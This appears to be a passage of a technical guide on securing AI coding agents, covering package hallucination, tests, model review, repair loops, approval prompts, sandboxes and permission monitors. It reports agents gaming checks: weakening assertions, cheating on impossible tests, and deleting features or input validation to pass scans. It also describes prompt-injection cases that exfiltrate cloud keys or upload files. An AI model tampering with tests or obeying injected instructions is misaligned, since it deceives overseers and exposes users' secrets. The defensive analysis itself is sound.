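| First scanner flags the change | 35 | 95 | 27% | 15 |
| Both checks flag it | 24.5 | 9.5 | 72% | 25.5 |
| Either check flags it | 45.5 | 180.5 | 20% | 4.5 |

Requiring both checks to flag a change removes nine tenths of the false alarms but lets ten more flawed changes through. Acting on an alarm from either check catches more flawed changes but raises more false alarms. A team can combine the two rules by blocking a merge automatically when both checks flag it and asking a person to review it when only one does.

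The result also depends on what the team scans. If a quarter of the changes were flawed, as might happen in difficult login or payment code, the first scanner alone would raise 175 real alarms and 75 false ones, so 70% would be real. The same tool can therefore be useful on one part of a product and raise mostly false alarms on another. Attacking the running program is a particularly good second check, because an attack that succeeds is very unlikely to be a false alarm.

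### Invented packages and outdated versions

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the invented names and publish malware under one of them. When a model later suggests the same name to someone else, that person's agent installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) each answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. Every model invented packages more often for Python than for JavaScript. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues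 had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models have therefore caught up, but the lowest rate has hardly changed.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models at once. Few attackers seem to have tried this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers may have registered some of the 25 names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov tested models without tools, and an agent that can look up a package before installing it may make fewer of these mistakes.

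Checking that a package name exists isn't enough, because the check passes as soon as an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the wrong names they produced already existed on PyPI, so the installer would have accepted them. These were low-quality packages that squat on a name or imitate a real package.

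A minimum package age deals with some of this. OWASP recommends treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and automatically blocking any below a set age. The delay gives registries and researchers time to find malware, although a patient attacker can wait it out. If the team also applies the minimum age to new versions of known packages, it holds back urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to make exceptions. An allowlist is stricter, since the agent can install only packages that someone in the organisation has approved, but that person then has to handle every request for a new one.

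A lockfile records the exact version and checksum of each package, including the packages that other packages need. The build pipeline can then install exactly what the developer tested, and a changed download fails the checksum. But if the agent has added a malicious package, the lockfile records that package too. In review, the lockfile is useful mainly because it shows every new package name, including those the agent never mentioned.

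Outdated versions are a more ordinary problem. A model trained on old code may pick a version that has since been found vulnerable. Audit tools such as `npm audit` compare the lockfile with a database of published flaws. They matter more when a security prompt leads the agent to add packages, as in Andročec's experiment. An audit can't detect malware that nobody has reported, and it may warn about a vulnerable function that the program never calls.

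The age limit and the allowlist have to apply at installation to protect the developer's machine as well as the product. A company can enforce them, for instance, with a server that passes on only approved packages. The audit can run again before the merge.

### Tests, and who wrote them

Running the program can reveal flaws that depend on an organisation's own rules if a test runs the changed code, but often none does. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. The agents included test changes in about half of the pull requests that changed code.

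When an agent does write tests, they show that the code does what the agent thinks it should do. If the agent hasn't realised that staff may see only their own customers' orders, neither its code nor its tests will include that rule. It can also make a failing test pass without fixing anything, for example by weakening the assertion, the line that states the expected result:

```python
# Original: staff in the north office must not see a southern customer's orders
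assert search(user=north_staff, name="O'Brien") == []

# Weakened: passes even if the search returns every order
assert search(user=north_staff, name="O'Brien") is not None
```

OWASP also warns about deleted tests, tests that assert the buggy behaviour, and misused mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component. If the agent replaces the database with a mock, the order-search test never executes any SQL, so it can't detect an injection flaw. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Many mocks are legitimate, so the difference is a reason to check them but doesn't prove tampering.

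Agents tamper with tests more often when they are under more pressure. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) set tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54.0% of attempts on one set of tasks, despite prompts meant to discourage it. That is an old model in an extreme situation, and everyday work looks better. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository, and for changes of similar size, pull requests that involved an agent were less likely to delete or modify tests, and more likely to add them, than those without one. But the sample leaves out any pull requests that reviewers rejected because of tampering.

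Agents' tests catch ordinary bugs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs into code that agents had repaired. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. Agents' tests are therefore worth keeping to protect against later mistakes. For security, a team needs tests from another source, such as the threat model. These could try an injection attack, an expired login, or access by a member of staff from the wrong office. A person should write the tests for access control and other critical functions, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. The pipeline can also flag any pull request that deletes a test or reduces the number of assertions.

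### Review by a second model

Wu and colleagues suggested using a second model as a reviewer because the models on LSCBench secured partly different sets of tasks. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how well models review code. The study used 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the change, its commit message and the repository, with no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it correctly explained the cause.

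| Reviewing model | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top four models could be due to chance, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol look like much better value than the other two. Detecting about three quarters of the 265 flaws is impressive, because all of them had got past whatever review the projects did at the time. But the collection excludes flaws that human reviewers caught, so the result doesn't show that models review better than people.

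In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four said the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic bug. A developer who acted on such a report might fix the wrong thing. On average, the agents found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory errors.

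The eight agents together missed 23 flaws. At their individual detection rates, they would together have missed fewer than one if their mistakes had been independent. Real checks tend to miss the same flaws, so the illustrative table above overstates how many more flaws a second check finds. The three leading agents together found about nine in ten, and further agents added little. A team may therefore gain more by pairing a model with a different kind of check, such as an attack on the running program, than by adding a third model.

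Tools built for security review don't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin cost about five times as much as ordinary Codex with the same model, and its detection rate was 8.3 points lower. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points, but it cost roughly ten times as much and produced more findings for someone to read.

On the benchmark, Grok 4.6 filed only 4% fewer findings after developers fixed the known flaw, and Opus 5.5 only 13% fewer, so most of their findings concern something else. Yang and colleagues didn't determine how many of those other findings were false alarms. They also cite evidence that a persuasive description can bias a reviewing model, so it makes sense to give the reviewer the change and the security requirements but not the first agent's description of its work.

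### What human reviewers look at

A person can judge whether a change makes sense for the organisation, but many changes get no visible human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories. GitHub showed no review for 61% of them. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from AI tools, 10% only from people and 31% from both, so people visibly reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests. People may have read others without leaving a comment.

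In repositories with pull requests from both AI agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human ones. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people examine agents' code.

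Human review is also slow. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, pull requests from Claude Code that received a human review waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first one. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than agents' other pull requests, and that maintainers merged fewer of them. Reviewers evidently take more care when a change is openly about security, but the repair of the order search would not be labelled as a security change.

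Reviewers tend to focus on the change they asked for. OWASP calls this anchoring and considers it the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no figures. For example, an agent asked to fix a search function might also update a lockfile, a build script and an unrelated test, but the reviewer reads only the search function.

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 successful patches from 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes in Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the same bug. Most of the additional edits were tests and documentation. The researchers then removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. About 11% of the blocks weren't needed to pass. Of the unneeded blocks they examined further, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for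 instance by hiding an error that it used to report.

By the same test, slightly more of the developers' own code was unnecessary, so agents are not clearly worse in this respect. But reviewers have more to read in an agent's patch, and the unnecessary code is less thoroughly tested. The agents' own tests caught 73.2% of the artificial bugs in necessary code and 31.2% of those in unnecessary code.

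A team can make an AI agent's edits outside the requested area harder to overlook. The pipeline can list every file changed outside that area, and the team can use GitHub's CODEOWNERS file to require a particular person's approval for changes to build scripts, rules files and deployment settings. The agent can also split its work, for example by submitting a search fix and a lockfile update as separate pull requests.

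### Sending findings back to the agent

When a check finds a problem, the team can give the finding to the agent, let it repair the code and run the checks again. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built such a loop for use while the code is being written, called a just-in-time pipeline. It has seven stages:

1. A model writes a Python program from a short description.
2. CodeQL and Bandit, a scanner for Python, examine the program.
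3. At the same time, a second model call, the validator, looks for flaws independently.
4. The pipeline adds background to the validator's findings: known attack techniques, real vulnerabilities of the same type and advice for Python.
5. The first model repairs the program.
6. CodeQL and Bandit scan it again.
7. The pipeline stores the results.

The model received the validator's findings and the background in both versions, and the scanners' findings in only one. Surikov ran each version ten times with each of four Claude models on 26 programming tasks, for 80 runs in total.

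| Model | Scanner findings per program, first draft | After repair, validator's findings only | After repair, scanners' findings as well | Repairs that added a new type of finding, each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 21.5%, 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 20.4%, 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 18.5%, 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 18.5%, 18.1% |

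On average, scanner findings fell by 42% in the first version and 57% in the second. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6's code was cleanest after the scanners' findings were used to repair it, so a team should judge a model by its code after scanning and repair.

The 42% is better evidence of improvement than the 57%, because in the second version the model's input included findings from the same scanners that later checked its output. It could therefore remove what the scanners flag without making the program safer. Surikov also counted a minor warning the same as an SQL injection flaw and didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair that deleted the vulnerable feature would have counted as a success.

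Agents sometimes get rid of defects by removing part of the new feature, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in 44 of 125 runs in Wynter's experiment when it reviewed defective pull requests without outside help. Findings from CodeAssure stated where each problem was and what the repair should achieve. With these findings, the share of runs that fixed every defect, compiled and kept the feature rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Sonnet with the findings cost $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for Fable without them.

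Part of that gain came from a rule against deleting files. When Wynter switched off the check that flags deleted files, the number of runs in which the agent removed a feature rose from 0 to 17 for Fable and from 2 to 29 for Sonnet. The agents without CodeAssure often had no way to know the project's rules, so the experiment mainly shows the value of telling an agent which rule it broke and where. On pull requests with no defect, agents working without the checker usually edited the code anyway, while agents using it made no code edits when it reported nothing to fix.

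Raw scanner output may not contain enough detail to guide a repair, so *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tried feedback in which GPT-4o first explains the CodeQL finding and suggests a fix. The validator and background material in Surikov's pipeline serve the same purpose.

### When repeated repair adds flaws

Each repair can introduce a new flaw. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten secure programs in C and Java and had GPT-4o improve them ten times in a row with no human review. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Over the whole experiment, requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124 and requests for better security to 38. Most of the prompts did not ask for a repair, and none supplied scanner findings, so the result applies more to repeated, open-ended revision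 than to a loop like Surikov's.

Scanning each revision for flaws doesn't necessarily keep AI-written code secure. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano revise small programs over ten rounds and rejected any version in which Semgrep found new flaws. By Semgrep's count, no program got worse. But Claude Opus 4.5, as reviewer, judged that 20.8% of them had lost some other protection, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. In one case, the model deleted the function that validated user input when asked to simplify the code. Semgrep missed such changes because it looks for dangerous code and had no rule against removing a safeguard.

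The gap between 12.5% and 20.8% is weak evidence that the scanner made matters worse, because it comes from a small set of programs and depends on another model's judgment. It is better evidence that code can lose protections and still pass a scan. When Chen and colleagues also blocked changes that removed validation functions, permission checks and similar code, the figure fell to 2.1%, but with these stricter checks the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

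The largest experiment suggests that serious setbacks are less common when the model receives specific findings. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) analysed 5,968 repair histories for Terraform, a language that describes cloud servers and storage. After each round, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large received the errors from a security scanner and tried again, up to five times. In 13.8% of the histories, a security check that had passed later failed. Many of these cases were ambiguous because one check can apply to several resources. If two storage areas pass and only one later fails, the check has both passed and failed. Counting only clear-cut failures lowered the figure to 3.3%, but this excludes some real ones, such as the storage area that lost its protection.

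The rounds with setbacks changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, and most involved adding, removing or rearranging whole resources. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but limiting the number of rounds and the size of each repair takes little effort.

For the order search, such a loop would rerun every check, including the tests the agent can't edit, after each repair. It would reject any version that deletes a test or an access check, and keep the best version so far because the last one may be worse. If problems remain after three rounds, a person should take over with the list of findings and the changes the agent has already tried.

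## Limiting what the agent can execute, read and contact

An agent can delete files or send out keys while it is still working on a change, before any merge checks run. To prevent this, a team has to control the agent's commands, files and network connections as it works. The simplest control is to ask the developer to approve each command, but people soon stop reading the requests. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A sandbox enforces its limits even when no one is paying attention, but it has to allow whatever the task needs, and an attacker can misuse anything it allows.

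### Approval prompts and fatigue

An approval prompt shows the developer an action the agent wants to take and pauses the agent until the developer allows or refuses it. Claude Code launched with these prompts as its main protection. It could read files freely but needed permission for edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

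Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces prompts, but neither point explains why testers refused less often as the prompts added up.

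That product, auto mode, uses a second model as a classifier, and this classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project, and it checks most other actions in two stages. A quick first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass reconsiders only the flagged actions and reduces that rate to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so neither can make it classify an action as safe.

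The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised in an earlier test. In most of these cases it detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. Auto mode is therefore an improvement for people who approve prompts without reading them, but someone who reads every command carefully may do better without it.

Prompt injection tests provide less evidence about the classifier's effect. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. No attacks succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded on average with the checks switched off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

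A sandbox can let an agent run commands within set limits without a prompt, so the developer has to decide only when the agent needs something outside them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, but having fewer prompts makes it easier for developers to read each one.

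People also seem to think harder about approving a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. For issue 123, a developer could review the plan for the search fix and let routine commands run in the sandbox without approval.

### Who enforces each layer

Limits outside the model matter most when a harmful instruction looks legitimate. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the instruction came from the user, model-based defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access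 would have stopped the attack.

The table lists the main layers, roughly from weakest to strongest. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Layer | Who or what enforces it | What it isolates | Cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The developer | Nothing, once the developer agrees | Interruptions and fading attention | A few serious actions, such as a deployment |
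| Command allow and deny lists | The harness | Nothing, once a program starts | Keeping the lists current | Reducing prompts inside another layer |
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's kernel | Chosen folders and network hosts | Slightly slower file access, some incompatible tools | One developer on a familiar project |
| Container | The same kernel, which gives the container its own view of the system | Files, processes and network | Building and updating an image | Unattended work on code from known contributors |
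| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A program that handles most system calls before they reach the real kernel | The same as a container, with much less contact with the real kernel | Some speed | Code or text from strangers |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The processor and a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines | A whole system with its own kernel | More to operate, less visible to security software | Work for several customers on shared machines |

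A command list checks the text of a command against patterns, so the harness can run `pytest` without asking and refuse `git push`. The patterns don't limit what an allowed program does, so a rule that allows Python allows anything a Python script can do. In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python or Node. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside so that the classifier can review the commands.

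An operating-system sandbox applies to the allowed program as well. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. The sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it is still able to read, and one with unrestricted file access can alter system files that the network limits depend on.

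In Claude Code, this sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic notes that the built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and that local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine covers those tools and servers too.

A virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the hypervisor and the code that emulates hardware devices. Firecracker leaves out most of the device-emulation code. According to Anthropic, it can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, so start-up time is rarely a reason to avoid it. Other practical drawbacks can matter more. When Anthropic ran its desktop agent Cowork inside a virtual machine, customers' security software couldn't see what happened inside it, and Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine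 failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine but kept code execution inside.

All these sandboxes occasionally have flaws, which must be patched quickly. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor and the hypervisors proved dependable, while a network proxy the company wrote itself failed. A team should therefore prefer widely used components to ones it writes itself.

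### What Claude Code, Codex and Copilot allow by default

The products start from different assumptions:

| Product | What it can change without asking | Network access | Where a person or classifier steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Files in the project, and whatever approved commands affect | No fixed list of hosts unless the user turns on the sandbox | The classifier reviews commands, and the user takes over after repeated blocks |
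| Codex on a developer's computer | Files in the workspace | Off for commands | The user approves changes elsewhere and network access |
| Codex cloud | Files in an isolated container | On during setup, then off | Someone can allow internet access for the environment |
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch, from a temporary environment | Restricted | A person reviews and merges the result |

Codex relies first on technical limits on file and network access, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes. It keeps the Git directory and its own settings read-only, even inside the writable workspace. A user can have a second model decide on exceptions in their place, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the limits themselves stay the same.

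Claude Code relies first on the classifier. The user turns on its operating-system sandbox separately, with the `/sandbox` command. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start in auto mode, but scripted runs with no chosen mode start in manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, program or approval tool grants it.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox is a large improvement, but its default settings are broader than issue 123 needs. Commands can write only to the project folder but can read almost the whole computer, including keys in the developer's home folder. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may request permission to retry it outside. These project settings close the gaps:

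```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The second and third settings stop commands from running unprotected. The last two block commands from reading the home folder, except for the project inside it. The password file from the threat model should be kept outside the project. Anthropic gives `allowRead` precedence over `denyRead`, so a rule blocking only that file might have no effect. The file and web tools still need their own permission rules.

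### A policy for issue 123

Since issue 123 contains text from strangers and the agent will run without supervision, the example puts the whole agent in a container. The developer's script first makes a disposable copy of the project without the password file. The policy then looks like this:

| Resource | Allowed | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The project copy, the programming language and installed libraries | The container's file mounts |
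| Writing | The `shop/search` and `tests/search` folders, temporary files | The container's file mounts |
| Commands | Search files, run tests, start the program, show changes with `git diff` | Rules in the agent's settings |
| Network | The model provider's service and nothing else | A proxy outside the container |
| Resources | 4 GB of memory, two processor cores, 200 processes | The container runtime |
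| Lifetime | One session of at most two hours | The script, which then deletes the container and the copy |

The main part of the script is one command:

```bash
docker run --rm -it --init \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --tmpfs /home/agent \
  --network none \
  --memory 4g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 200 \
  -v "$COPY":/work:ro \
  -v "$COPY/shop/search":/work/shop/search \
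  -v "$COPY/tests/search":/work/tests/search \
  -v "$PROXY_SOCKET":/run/proxy.sock \
  issue-agent
```

The project is read-only (`ro`) except for the two folders mounted again below it, so the agent can't change AGENTS.md, the build scripts or the access-control tests. The container has no network connection of its own. It can send requests only through a socket to the proxy on the developer's computer, which forwards them to one host. The proxy also adds the model provider's key, so the key never enters the container.

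The command rules add little protection here because the agent can write and run a test, and a test is an ordinary program that can do anything the container permits. The rules mainly keep the agent from wasting time on commands that will fail. The memory and process limits keep a runaway test from slowing the developer's computer, but capping the bill for calls to the model requires a separate spending limit.

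Under this policy, the agent can't reach the cloud keys or the GitHub token, and an accidental deletion destroys only a copy. The policy offers almost no protection against one threat in the threat table, that the agent could weaken the search function, because the agent must be able to edit that function.

### Which steps fail, and how to widen the policy

Several steps of the original task no longer work:

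| Step | Result under the policy | Safer way to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Fails, because GitHub isn't an allowed host | The script downloads the report before the session and adds it as a file |
| Read the repository and plan | Works | No change |
| Edit the search function | Works, unless the fault is in `db/query.py` | Make that module's folder writable after a person has seen why |
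| Reproduce the crash | Fails without a database | Start a temporary database in the container with invented customers |
| Install a package | Fails, because no package registry is allowed | Include approved packages in the image before the session |
| Run the tests | Mostly works, but the test tool may be unable to save its cache | Put the cache in the temporary folder |
| Open a pull request | Fails, because there is no GitHub access or token | Export the changes, and let a person check and push them |

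The solutions for reading the issue, installing packages and opening the pull request each move a step outside the container instead of giving the agent more access. Codex cloud handles packages similarly. Its setup phase has network access to install dependencies. Before the agent starts, Codex cloud removes the environment's secrets and, by default, turns off network access.

When the agent needs more access during the session, the team should add only the folder or host it needs. If a tool has to write outside the project, Anthropic recommends allowing that path in its sandbox instead of running the whole tool outside the sandbox. A log of blocked attempts can help the team identify missing permissions, but it doesn't prove that the agent needs them, because a hijacked agent also produces blocked attempts.

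Network access is the hardest permission to widen safely. Allowing a host name covers everything the host offers, so allowing `github.com` for downloads may also allow uploads. A company package server that supplies only approved packages is a much narrower exception. OpenAI's managed policy for its own staff's use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

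### Rules for tool calls and data flows

File and network rules can be too coarse for an agent that works through tools. If the agent has a GitHub tool, reading issue 123 and commenting on issue 745 may be requests to the same host. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide how specific a rule should be. Rules about single clicks or keystrokes break easily, while very general rules may be impossible to enforce.

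Progent, a research system for controlling agents' privileges, applies its rules to each tool call. A policy could allow the issue-reading tool only for issue 123 and block the comment-posting tool. Progent checks calls outside the model, as the gate in Dhuri's experiment does. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) place Progent among the defences that enforce fixed policies instead of relying on another model to spot attacks. They object that most such defences look at one interaction between agent and tool at a time. An agent may be allowed both to read private code and to post a public comment, yet the two calls together can leak the code.

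The SEAgent system uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot relax. The administrator labels each agent, tool and database with properties such as its sensitivity. SEAgent records how information moves between them and checks each path against the rules. It can allow the next action, block it or refer it to the user. For example, a rule could block any path from a private repository to a public comment, even if the agent passes the text through several steps or another agent.

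In tests by Ji and colleagues, the defence SEAgent reduced attack success rates to 0%, including for prompt injection and confused deputy attacks between agents. Its task success rate matched that of an unprotected agent, whereas IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, lowered task success by up to 34%. The tests used general tool-using agents, so the results may not apply to coding, where a single shell command can read files, run programs and contact a server. SEAgent also assumes that tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its privileges only when an attacker prompts it to. Anthropic's incident log includes cases with no attacker, such as an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

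### Permissions that end with the subtask

A policy can also become too broad during a task. If the fix for issue 123 needs a change in `db/query.py`, the agent needs write access to that module only until the change passes its tests. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws such permissions. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, the ones it may request later, the events that end them and the actions that are always forbidden.

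In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two modules:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py` and its test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract covers this request, so PORTICO issues temporary tokens for reading and editing the file.
4. The agent uses the tokens to make the change.
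5. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the tokens. Any later attempt to use them fails.

Only events from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO itself started, can end or renew a permission. The agent cannot do so by stating that it has finished or still needs the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with broader access, using an agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B. The tests included 17 scenarios that tempted the agent with forbidden resources and 37 coding tasks, many of which needed something outside the initial permissions. The agent attempted each one five times.

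| Access | Runs with a forbidden action, first set | Tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, initial permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The gap between 21% and 87% suggests that a tight policy needs a way to be widened. The 0% shows only that the monitor enforced the contract, not that the contract was right, because the same contract defines both what PORTICO blocks and what the scorer counts as forbidden. The high rates for the sandbox and allowlist also depend on scenarios that placed forbidden files within reach.

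A separate comparison isolates the effect of withdrawing access. Both versions received the same temporary permissions at the same time, but only one cancelled them. After the subtask ended, the agent could reread the file in all ten runs without cancellation and in none with it. Six further cases tested an instruction to reuse an old token. PORTICO blocked all six, while without cancellation each led to a forbidden file change, Git change or network request.

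Every version, including the one with full access, completed all 14 tasks in real Python projects without a forbidden action. These tasks show that PORTICO can work on real code, but there were no failures for it to prevent. In additional runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version that kept its permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write, which may determine whether a team would use them for a small bug fix.

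### Testing whether a permission is needed

Policies tend to grow because people rarely notice extra permissions. Removing permissions and rerunning the task can reveal which ones the task doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to examine rules files, which may request access as part of an attack.

Their example is a task to rename a function. The rules file also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. A language model translates this into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server. Aletheia runs the task once with all three, then once without each of them, always from the same starting files and with the rules file unchanged. It classes a permission as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

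1. The code passes the functional tests when the agent has every requested permission.
2. The code also passes when the agent lacks this one.
3. Removing the permission really reduced the agent's access.

The third condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing access to one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. With *n* permissions, the method needs *n* + 1 runs.

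Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rules files in the test and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking each harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22. Shi and colleagues used only one task, renaming a function, and one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function almost never requires an upload or a search for passwords, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for a task that has a legitimate reason to contact a server. The reported figures don't measure how many attacks would succeed with Aletheia in use.

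A team could apply the same test to its own policy for routine bug fixes. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, since the agent might have failed for another reason. The team also can't safely remove every permission that the agent managed without when it was removed alone. An agent with two editing tools can finish after losing one of them, but perhaps not after losing both. The team therefore needs to test the reduced policy as a whole, on several typical tasks.

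### Harm that stays inside the limits

A sandbox can work as configured and still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so its network rules allow that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could lead the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. It now rejects any request that doesn't carry the session's own credentials, and Anthropic recommends treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function it offers. The policy for issue 123 has the same weakness, because it allows the model provider's service. Its proxy should accept only the requests the agent needs and send them under the team's own account.

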